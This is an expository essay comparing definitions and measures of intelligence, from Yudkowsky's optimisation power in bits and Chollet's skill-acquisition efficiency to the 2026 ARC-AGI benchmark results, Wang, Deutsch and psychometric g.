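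The choice of baseline can change a score enormously. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The best world is worth 1 bit if the baseline is a random choice between the buttons, but a vast number of bits if the baseline is what would happen without any buttons. In the second case, credit for nearly all the bits belongs to whoever built the device. The reader also pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score can depend mostly on the surroundings, and suggested that finding the right default distribution is practically the whole problem.

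*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests that when people judge each other's intelligence, they take a base level for granted and give obvious solutions a high probability, rather than using random choice as the baseline. Suppose a random generator would find a solution once in a million tries, and half of all competent adults would find it. The solution then counts as about 20 bits measured against the generator and 1 bit measured against the adults. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress. They were comparing programs' solutions with ones obvious to humans, and the programs of the time often did worse.

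This problem resembles the one with reference machines in Legg and Hutter's formula, but it is milder. An experimenter can sometimes measure the baseline by running the set-up without the agent, and two agents in the same set-up can share that baseline. A chess player and a car designer work in different set-ups, so their bits are harder to compare.

### From optimisation power to intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements to optimisation power as measured in bits. The first is breadth, which Deep Blue lacked. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The second is efficiency. Natural selection has produced results in many domains, but human engineers work faster and with less computation.

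He suggests that humans are efficient because they can think about a whole class of designs at once, but he treats this as a hypothesis about human intelligence and leaves it out of the definition. The definition is therefore still based on effects, but an observer who sees only the result cannot judge efficiency, which depends on what the process consumed.

Yudkowsky gives no formula for breadth. Adding up bits across domains would let those with huge numbers of outcomes dominate the total. A program that can only write ten million zeros would score about 10 million bits, while an agent that achieves one-in-a-million results in a thousand different fields would score only about 20,000. A usable total would need weights for the domains, which Legg and Hutter tried to set by simplicity.

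### Dividing by resources

*Optimization* suggests measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Yudkowsky had heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He thought these resources should count against the system rather than in its favour.

Some correction for the resources used does seem necessary. As a commenter on the post pointed out, without one the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and picks the best. Armstrong thought the measure already took care of this, since an exhaustive search that needs a century will score zero if somebody is going to smash the machine in a year. His opponent replied that the same search then gets one score after ten minutes and another after ten years. Armstrong accepted that the score belongs to a whole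 system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. This is coherent, but the score then can't distinguish a clever method from a large supply of resources, which was the purpose of dividing by resources.

Division does not achieve this purpose either, as the simplest possible searcher shows. Suppose an agent picks n outcomes at random from a very large number of equally likely ones and keeps the best. On average, that outcome ranks in about the top 1/n, so blind search scores roughly log₂(n) bits. The exact average score is slightly higher because the agent occasionally gets lucky.

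| Random tries | Average bits | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 14.1 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.8 | 0.00002 |

Each time a blind searcher doubles its number of tries, it gains only about one bit, so its bits per try fall the longer it searches. By this measure, the most intelligent blind searcher is the one that guesses once and stops. It can even outscore a skilled agent, since one that gets a one-in-a-million result in 100 tries scores 0.2 bits per try, a seventh of the score for the single guess.

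Yudkowsky soon saw that the ratio was unsatisfactory. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he says the second mind is probably better designed. The table suggests this is because doubling the effort would bring a blind searcher only one more bit, whereas the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller than the first mind's.

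The economist Robin Hanson objected that a single total for "resources" makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which gives output as a function of several separate inputs and shows how much an increase in each would add. Yudkowsky replied that this also requires a way of valuing the inputs. If a mind would give up one unit of memory for two of processing, the reason might be that memory is worth twice as much or that the mind uses processing badly. Market prices don't settle this, because a society of foolish investors will have foolish prices. He conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He still wanted to account for resources somehow, so that natural selection, with 3.85 billion years and some 10⁴⁴ experiments, would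 not look as intelligent as human engineers.

### Surplus over blind search

A better correction is to subtract the bits that blind search would average with the same number of tries. Blind search averages 7.5 bits in 100 tries, so the skilled agent with 20 bits from 100 tries has a surplus of 12.5 bits. The single guesser and the blind searcher with a million tries both have an average surplus of zero. The surplus measures, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, how many times as many tries blind search would need to average the same score. To average 20 bits, blind search would need about 590,000 tries, which is 5,900 times as many as the skilled agent used, and the base-2 logarithm of 5,900 is about 12.5.

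*Efficiency Theory* (2011) suggested a similar idea, a universal measure of efficiency that would compare a solution with brute force. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, apply a similar comparison to living things. They hope to resolve a dispute about whether organisms and tissues without neurons can have cognition, and they define biological intelligence as search efficiency. This is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the energy dissipated by a random walk to the energy dissipated by the organism's own search. If a cell wandering at random would use 10,000 units of energy before finding food, and a cell that senses its way there uses 100, the second cell has a search efficiency of 2. If each try used the same amount of energy, the skilled agent above would have a search efficiency of about 3.8, which is its surplus of 12.5 bits converted to base-10 units.

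Chis-Ciure and Levin's version has the advantage of not needing to count tries. An animal that thinks for a minute and then acts once has made one try, but their measure can include the energy it spent thinking. The measure may not include work done earlier, though. A cell may need little energy to find food because its senses evolved over millions of generations, and a lookup table takes little energy to consult after someone has filled it in.

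Subtraction does not solve the problem of trivial tasks either. The program that writes ten million zeros succeeds on its first try, so it has a surplus of nearly ten million bits. A large surplus in one domain shows that a search method suits that domain, but only a surplus across many domains, including some nobody designed the method for, would suggest something more like general intelligence.

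*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) returns to a ratio and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system converts irreversible information processing into goal-directed work. A physical denominator answers part of the complaint about resources, because it puts memory and processing on a common scale. But a ratio can still rank a small, efficient device above a much more capable machine. For example, Legg and Hutter's rat, which has a smaller brain than a human but learns equally well, would score higher than the human.

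### Measures that use value as well as rank

Other repairs have tried to make the measure sensitive to how good an outcome is. They replace the ordering with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change any choice the agent would make, so it shouldn't change the measure either.

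*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries setting the zero at the worst outcome, then asking what share of the expected utility under the baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 4 and 8 and default probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The best contributes 2 of the expected 3 units, so achieving it scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −992 and no chance of happening puts all the real outcomes close to 1,000 units above the worst, and raises the score for the best to 1.99 bits. The review says that such an addition would push the score towards zero, but by its formula the score approaches the 2 bits that rank alone would give as the imaginary outcome gets worse. The objection holds whichever way the score moves, because an impossible disaster should not affect it.

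The review also examines an approach by John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is mathematically the same as minimising the expected length of a message describing the outcome, if the code gives shorter descriptions to better outcomes. The approach gives a measure in bits, but each extra bit is just one extra unit of utility, so multiplying the utilities by ten multiplies the bits by ten.

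In August 2023, three months after the review, the same group proved a result that explains these failures. They listed six conditions for a measure that compares an action with the baseline. The score should vary smoothly with the probabilities and utilities. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, should not change it. It should be zero if the action leaves expected utility at the baseline, and if one action has higher expected utility than another, it should also have a higher score. The score of a random mixture of two actions should be the weighted average of their scores. The group proved that only expected utility, measured from the baseline in some chosen unit, meets all six conditions.

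In the earlier case with outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the baseline average is 7/3. With the gap between best and worst as the unit, guaranteeing the 3 scores 0.17 and the coin toss scores −0.08. These scores put the actions in the right order, but they don't measure how rare the results are. The theorem doesn't rule out that some ingenious choice of unit would produce a more interesting measure, and the group took the theorem as only moderately strong evidence that none would.

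One option is to drop a condition. Scott Garrabrant proposed measuring how far an action has to disturb the baseline probabilities, and counting only the smallest disturbance that would do as well. This fails only the condition on averages, but it scores certainty oddly. If a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the good one to 75% scores 0.21 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.3 bits. Making it certain scores infinitely many bits, even though that may take only the flip of a switch, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives it 1 bit.

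One reader objected to the conditions, asking why a menial job should count as more optimisation than getting away with an armed robbery if the job pays more but the robbery is harder. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. One side wants to measure difficulty and the other benefit, and the theorem suggests that a single number is unlikely to capture both.

Alex Altair, who also works on defining optimisation, thinks optimisation needs only an ordering of outcomes. An agent choosing between gambles has to know how much better one outcome is than another, but in natural selection mutations arise and some organisms die without any such comparison. Dovetail, a research group, likewise defines an optimising system as one that moves up a given ordering of states, though it notes that the terminology has not settled. But in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization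 Frame* (2024), Mateusz Bagiński calls such definitions quite limiting. He seems to have the better case for measuring intelligence, since weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss is a large part of what intelligent agents do.

### Optimisation without a separate optimiser

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) drops the separation between the agent and the thing it changes. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, despite disturbances along the way. His first example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or give the wrong answer after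 such a change. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls from a half-built house at night, the builders put them back the next day.

Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is, while Flint looks at how much disturbance the process can withstand. For Flint, a ball in a valley counts as an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever one puts it, but it is a weak one because a barrier will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance. A tree also counts, since it keeps growing upwards after losing a branch, although it can't be meaningfully divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

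This definition gives a clear answer in some cases where bits don't. A lottery win is improbable, but the definition excludes it because the winner would have lost if someone had disturbed the draw. It still needs a baseline of some kind, because calling the target set small compared with the starting set requires a way to measure their sizes. The definition also excludes some impressive problem-solving. A program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve in one step doesn't move gradually towards its target, so nobody can disturb it along the way.

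Flint's idea would be a poor definition of intelligence by itself, though he wasn't trying to define it. A ball doesn't need to learn anything about its valley, whereas a general agent has to succeed in surroundings it didn't know beforehand. One could extend the idea by counting an object as solving a task if adding it to the surroundings turns them into an optimising system for the task's target. The object's generality would then depend on how many different tasks it can solve, how fast, and against how much disturbance. This measure replaces improbability with robustness, but we would still have to specify which tasks matter.

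### Steering and prediction

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed his definition as the necessary and sufficient meaning of "intelligence". By 2013 he was more cautious. He compared anyone who defines intelligence at the outset to an early scientist who is asked what fire is and answers "the release of phlogiston" instead of pointing at the flames. Such a definition is part of a theory and may be wrong. He also doubted that the narrowness of a target corresponded well to anything in the historical record, and he thought it might be better to point to the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" when discussing how fast machines might improve.

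The 2025 companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts prediction alongside steering. The 2008 definition mentioned only steering, and prediction was at most a means to it. With prediction included, a system that forecasts the weather superbly but never acts on its forecasts can count as intelligent. The companion's comparison with engines also leaves efficiency out, since an engine that wastes fuel is still an engine.

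Yudkowsky still measures optimisation in bits. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also called *Optimization*, which he last edited in May 2026, gives a one-in-a-million solution 19.9 bits. But it describes an optimisation process as one that searches for actions and plans "predicted to hit" improbable targets, so the description covers how the process works as well as what it achieves. The entry also counts natural selection as an optimiser, even though natural selection doesn't predict anything.

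## Intelligence as a way of learning, predicting or explaining

Trial and error can produce results as improbable as those of foresight, and a measure in bits then scores the two equally. Other definitions focus on the difference between them, and identify intelligence with learning a lot from a little, adapting under limited resources, predicting, or creating explanations. Each offers an explanation of why a system succeeds, which a list of its successes can't do. But an observer then has to detect the process, and the easiest way is usually by its results.

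### Learning much from little

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known account of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He regards skill as the output of a process and intelligence as the process itself. Skill alone is a poor guide, because developers can raise it almost at will by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on his definition, calls this "buying" skill. In reduced form, Chollet's measure is

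intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning, whether evolution or a programmer put it there. Experience is the information about the solution that the training data add to what the system already has. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is missing from both the starting knowledge and the best fit to the training data. Chollet defines all three by the lengths of shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter define complexity. His full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over the courses of training a system might receive.

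Suppose two systems reach 90 per cent on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long, and both start with 20 of those bits. The quick learner sees ten examples, each containing three bits that are new to it. The slow learner sees ten million examples, which overlap heavily. Each contains on average only 0.03 bits that it has not yet absorbed, and because it absorbs so little of this, it meets the same information repeatedly. In both cases, half of the solution is in neither the starting knowledge nor the data. A third system also reaches 90 per cent, because a programmer typed in the solution.

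| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Solution typed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.00015 | 0 |

The quick learner scores 6,000 times as high as the slow one. This ratio is smaller than the millionfold difference in the number of examples they used because the formula counts information, not examples. The program with the typed-in solution scores zero because it had nothing left to work out. An ordinary test report would show the same result for all three systems. The formula gives a reason to expect their results to differ when the task changes, since the quick learner will need a few more examples, the slow one will need millions, and the program will need its programmer to revise the solution.

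Chen objects that learners don't improve at a constant rate. One student may reach 90 per cent quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and overtakes her. Chollet's formula requires a target level of skill for each task, so raising the target could reverse the students' ranking. Chen also thinks the definition wrongly implies that people become less intelligent with age. This objection is weaker, because psychologists have long reported that adults get worse at solving unfamiliar problems as they age. Bennett considers Chollet's measure as subjective as Legg and Hutter's, from which it descends, because both depend on program length, which varies with the machine that interprets the program.

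### The ARC tests in late 2026

Nobody can compute the formula for a real system, so Chollet designed tasks that limit priors and experience. Each puzzle in the first two versions of his test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object. Memorising old puzzles should help little with new ones.

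ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people took when they first played it. A player gets 100 per cent by finishing every level at least as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presents this scoring method as the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series.

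The best verified score was 0.51 per cent in March, 7.78 per cent in early July and 30.16 per cent by the end of that month. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent, using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November its successor GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5, 95.8 and 100 per cent on the three versions, according to an ARC Prize score table. Smaller systems have also improved in the foundation's annual contest, where entrants run their systems offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner scored 91.25 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

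ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best models are now as efficient as people, measured by actions taken. But Lukas Donkers, who helped design the games, had told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that solving them would not amount to AGI, although failing to solve them would rule it out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar doubt, that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

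The score also differs from Chollet's formula in that it counts actions in a game, which measure experience, but does not adjust for what a model knew beforehand. When a model has been trained on a large part of the internet, nobody knows how much of that prior knowledge is relevant. *ARC Prize 2025* concluded that the reasoning of current models depended on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this had produced new forms of contamination. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters that its makers trained from scratch and that scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. If it relied on far less prior knowledge to solve the puzzles than GPT-6.2 did, Chollet's formula might rank it higher.

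The ARC-AGI-3 score does not penalise reasoning either, although reasoning costs money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. More reasoning can also save money. With ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning effort and 38.6 per cent for about $48,000 at medium effort. Medium effort cost more because the model reasoned less about each action and needed more actions.

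It isn't obvious which system is learning. The 99.9 per cent came from software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, whereas the standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent when its reasoning was preserved and 70.3 per cent with the standard software, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model's score tripled once it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also learn slowly. The measure therefore applies to a model together with its memory, much as Bennett would expect, and can't give the efficiency of the model alone.

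Efficient learning can also come from many ingredients together. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes scores of 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to many complementary choices of design and training. This makes it doubtful that Chollet's definition specifies a mechanism at all. The definition takes account of what went into a system's results as well as the results themselves, but it is still a ratio calculated by a fixed rule and leaves open how the system learns. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's scheme, that makes it an intervening variable. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word.

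### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

Wang, whose criteria for a good definition came up earlier, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" means that the system has finite memory and processing power, has to respond in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. It therefore can't wait for all the relevant facts or consider every possibility. It has to rely on past experience, even though the next case may be different, and spend its limited time on what seems most promising.

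Wang's definition explains why intelligent systems make mistakes, whereas a record of results shows only that they do. A person who has met a hundred friendly dogs and reaches out to a dangerous one has made a mistake by generalizing from past experience, but a creature with limited experience can hardly do without that method. The definition also gives Wang a reason to exclude the ordinary sorting program, which has nothing to adapt to because it has a procedure that always works and enough time to run it. AIXI, which is at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, fails for a similar reason, since it has unlimited computing power. Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), draws uncertain conclusions from whatever evidence it has and revises them as more arrives.

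Wang sorts definitions of AI by how a machine is supposed to resemble a human mind. It may resemble the mind in structure, as a model of the brain does, or in behaviour, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. It may also do so in capability, by solving problems people need intelligence to solve, or in functions such as perception, memory and reasoning. Wang prefers resemblance in principle, where the machine follows the same general rule as the mind even if its parts and behaviour differ. Behaviour and capability give definitions by effect, structure and principle give definitions by mechanism, and a list of functions can give either kind. The typology helps to explain why researchers talk past one another, since progress on one kind of resemblance need not bring progress on the others. For example, a researcher who wants to simulate the brain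 would not consider a simulation a failure because it can't play chess.

In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on Wang's article, along with his reply. Peter Stone, an AI researcher, argued for a broader definition. Sutton defended McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and accepted that a thermostat has a little intelligence and a person much more. Wang and Sutton disagree mostly about whether a definition needs to include the conditions a system works under. In Wang's view, intelligence solves the problem of achieving goals without enough knowledge and time, and a machine that has enough of both doesn't face that problem.

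The main difficulty with Wang's definition is that it sets conditions for intelligence but gives no scale for measuring it. Every physical system has finite resources, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar adapts in some sense, so the definition needs a way to measure how much a system adapts. Bennett says that adapting with limited resources implies the ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. If so, success at satisfying goals is the obvious scale, but Wang's definition then differs from Legg and Hutter's mainly in excluding some successful systems.

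It is also hard to say which part of a system must change for the system to count as adapting. Critics of language models often point out that the models' weights, or internal settings, stay fixed after training. Frieder's agents don't train weights on the ARC-AGI-3 games they play. They try short batches of actions and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the hypotheses they have ruled out, within nine hours on one graphics processor. The model stays the same, but the model and its files together adapt to new games in limited time.

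### Predicting, and profiting from it

In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, treats prediction as the core of intelligence in both living things and machines. To predict what a mathematician will write after "it follows that", a system has to follow the proof, and to predict what a friend will do, it needs some grasp of what she wants. Predicting enough things well enough would therefore require most of the abilities that people call intelligent. An organism also has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and his definition of intelligence includes influencing one's future as well as modelling and predicting it.

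Chen describes a related theory from neuroscience, predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. His example is a student who has moved house and allows 30 minutes for the walk to school. After 20 minutes she is only halfway, so she revises her prediction, realizes she will be late, and runs. A record of results would show that she arrived on time. Predictive processing also explains how she did it, and implies that she would have been late if she hadn't noticed the error. The theory may also explain why intelligence tests work as they do. Chen cites David Gamez's argument that many test items, such as number series and the patterns in Raven's matrices, require people to predict the next item in a sequence.

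But a weather model also predicts, and most people wouldn't call it intelligent. Two people may both foresee rain and only one take an umbrella. If intelligence is accurate prediction, they are equally intelligent, even though only one benefits from the prediction. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. He distinguishes spontaneous prediction, which is slow, needs no outside trigger and revises its probabilities as evidence comes in, from reactive prediction, which relies on fast pattern recognition, as when someone dodges a truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability", which consists of thinking of actions available to the agent and judging how good the resulting states would be.

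The addition makes goal achievement part of the definition again. Benefit has to be judged by some standard, and Chen uses what the agent values, which may be its family's welfare instead of its own. Gainability is then very close to success at the agent's goals, and the definition resembles the split between predicting and steering in the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It differs from a definition purely by effect because the benefit must come from the prediction. A lottery winner gains a great deal but didn't foresee the numbers, so his win doesn't count. In another of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. On Chen's account, the second is more intelligent because she gained more from the same forecast.

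Chen himself weakens the link, however, by saying that an agent with poor predictions but many possible actions would still count as highly intelligent because of its superior gainability. Someone who tries many things and keeps what works could then qualify with hardly any foresight, and it would be hard to distinguish her from a blind searcher under this definition. He could restore the link by requiring both parts, but then some inventive people with poor foresight would count as unintelligent.

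His proposed test has the advantage of measuring the two parts separately. A laundry robot in a simulated world reports when it expects rain and when the washing should come in, and the tester compares these reports with the weather. At the end, the tester also measures how wet the clothes are. Wet clothes despite accurate forecasts would suggest that the robot failed to use its predictions, while dry clothes after bad forecasts would suggest luck or a sound habit. But both measurements are still of performance, at forecasting and at laundry.

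Chen concluded that current AI agents lack spontaneous prediction and gainability, and so can't count as intelligent. The ARC-AGI-3 results are hard to reconcile with the claim about spontaneous prediction. GPT-6 Astra had to explore unfamiliar games, predict the effects of its actions and find out what counted as winning. ARC Prize reports that it turned game mechanics into compact logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of play. Someone could still deny gainability by arguing that winning doesn't benefit the model, but that objection is about whether the model has interests, and would apply equally to a perfect forecaster that played perfectly.

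### Creating explanations

Deutsch thinks that even perfect prediction could not replace explanation. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he imagined an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could tell the engineers that it would explode on take-off. To produce a better design, they would still have to understand why it would explode, so that they knew which changes were worth trying. They could instead submit designs at random until one passed, but such a blind search soon becomes hopeless.

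Deutsch argues that a good explanation accounts for what people see by something they don't see, and is hard to vary while still accounting for it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but another god with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary. It implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the north has winter, and assuming a different tilt changes the seasons it predicts.

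*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) turns this view into definitions. Knowledge is information that helps cause its own survival, through copying or retention. It is explanatory if it arises from conjecture, criticism and the correction of errors, describes unobserved mechanisms, and supports conclusions about what would happen if someone intervened. Intelligence is how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, while competence is the ability to use it. By these definitions, a pocket calculator contains knowledge but doesn't learn. Natural selection creates knowledge, stored in DNA, but has no intelligence because that knowledge isn't explanatory. Thomas rates many AI systems high on competence and low on intelligence, which is roughly how Chollet would describe a system whose skill comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data.

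The requirement about interventions covers something that a predictive record can miss. A system that has seen only past barometer readings and past weather can learn that a falling barometer predicts a storm without knowing whether the barometer causes the storm, the storm causes the reading, or falling air pressure causes both. All three possibilities can fit the same observations, but they imply different outcomes if someone pushes the needle down by hand. Thomas relies here on a standard result from Judea Pearl's work on causation, that observations alone don't in general determine the effects of interventions. This is a good argument against learning only by observation, but it has less force against a system that acts, because that system can push the needle, and its later predictions will reflect what happened.

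Thomas also argues that a language model can only choose among hypotheses its architecture already allows, and that training moves it around within this set without enlarging it. In Thomas's view, new hypotheses become possible when engineers change the design, for instance by adding an external memory. The agents that play ARC-AGI-3 make this less convincing. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the model divides the grid into objects, writes the game's mechanism as an executable program, checks the program against what happens, and revises it when it fails. This is conjecture and criticism about an unseen mechanism, on a small scale. The hypotheses are also written in a general programming language, which can express any computable rule. Thomas could reply that engineers supplied the arrangement, or that a game with a winning state is too confined to count. Deutsch would probably make the second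 objection too, given his low opinion of chess programs.

Harder cases have appeared outside the games. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Such a proof is new knowledge, and mathematicians value proofs partly for what they explain. But the joint result doesn't show how much of that knowledge Claude created. ARC Prize intends ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether systems can invent new ideas, which is closer to what Deutsch has in mind than solving puzzles. He would still object to any test with a fixed criterion of success.

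Thomas proposes three measures that he says don't depend on performance or reward in a fixed environment. To calculate the explanatory creation rate, he takes the new conjectures that change what the system expects from interventions, adds up the severities of the tests each one survives, and divides the total by the cost. Suppose a laboratory spends 10 units of money on two such conjectures and subjects both to tests with severities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If one survives all three and the other only the mildest, the rate is (1.6 + 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.18. A model that predicts very accurately but proposes no new mechanism scores zero. The other two measures are the number of questions about interventions that a system has become able to answer and how well its changes to a theory withstand criticism, both per unit of cost.

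These measures ignore ordinary task scores, but a conjecture survives a test when its predictions come true, so Thomas has replaced performance at tasks with performance at theorising. Someone also has to choose the tests, their severities and, for the second measure, a fixed family of questions about interventions. A system that asked a question outside that family would get no credit for it, which fits poorly with his definition of AGI as the unbounded creation of explanatory knowledge.

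### What any general intelligence would need

Another approach is to leave the mechanism open and ask what every possible mechanism must have. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 such requirements, reduced from an initial 30 and drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. Bakshi keeps a requirement only if a system without it could not meet his working definition of general intelligence in some substantial class of domains. Each requirement must also be independent of the others and have support from at least two separate traditions.

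Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and introduces the necessity test to separate what any general intelligence requires from what people merely happen to have. But a single example doesn't provide enough information to apply the test. Someone who had seen only birds fly might list feathers, hollow bones and flapping among the requirements of flight. To learn that they aren't required, she would need either an aeroplane or a theory of lift. Bakshi has no second general intelligence to examine, so he needs a comparable theory of intelligence. Agreement between disciplines isn't a good substitute, because they all study people. His legal argument for symbol grounding, for example, is that an agent whose symbols don't connect to the shared world can't be a witness or sign a contract. That shows what human institutions require of their participants,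 but a general intelligence might exist outside those institutions.

A system's success is equally poor evidence that its features are necessary. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* infers from the results of hybrid systems that high performance requires learning how to learn and compositional representations, which build complex ideas out of simpler parts. But a good score by a system with these features shows only that they are compatible with success. To show that they are necessary, one would have to show that no system without them could perform as well.

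Bakshi's working definition also brings the approach back to what intelligence achieves. It combines Legg and Hutter's breadth with Chollet's emphasis on acquiring skills, and takes general intelligence to be the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given "sufficient time and information". This gives the necessity test a definite standard, but the standard is a capability, and the test can show only that a requirement is necessary for that capability. Allowing enough time and information also removes most of Chollet's point, because the slow learner with ten million examples would meet the definition as well as the quick one, provided it could become competent in every domain.

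### Looking inside

Wang's conditions are the easiest to check without setting a task. An engineer could inspect a system's memory, its response to interruptions and the range of inputs it accepts, and so establish that it works with insufficient knowledge and resources, but could judge how well it adapts only from what it did next. Prediction leaves physical traces. Chen suggests measuring mismatch negativity, the brain's electrical response to an unexpected event, such as a wrong note in a regular series. People show it even while reading a book and ignoring the sounds, so it doesn't depend on their doing well at anything. But it shows only that the brain had an expectation. To find out whether one brain predicts better than another, a researcher has to compare their predictions with what happens.

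So none of these accounts can yet measure how intelligent a system is without measuring some kind of success. They aren't all definitions by effect, though, because evidence for a process is different from the process itself. A doctor who diagnoses an infection from a high temperature will withdraw the diagnosis on learning that the patient has just left a sauna, because the temperature was only evidence of infection. Similarly, an examiner who accepts Chollet's definition can disregard a score of 90 per cent on learning that a programmer typed in the answers. But she needs to know how the system got its skill, and the companies that train the largest AI models keep most of that information private.

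## Intelligence as a common cause of many abilities, or as an index of them

Psychologists can rarely trace how a person acquired her skills either, so for more than a century they have looked for the cause of intelligence in the pattern of test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be above average at continuing number series and at rotating shapes in her head. Psychologists call these correlations the positive manifold, and both defenders and critics of general intelligence accept that they exist. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the correlations recur across populations and sets of tests, and that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores.

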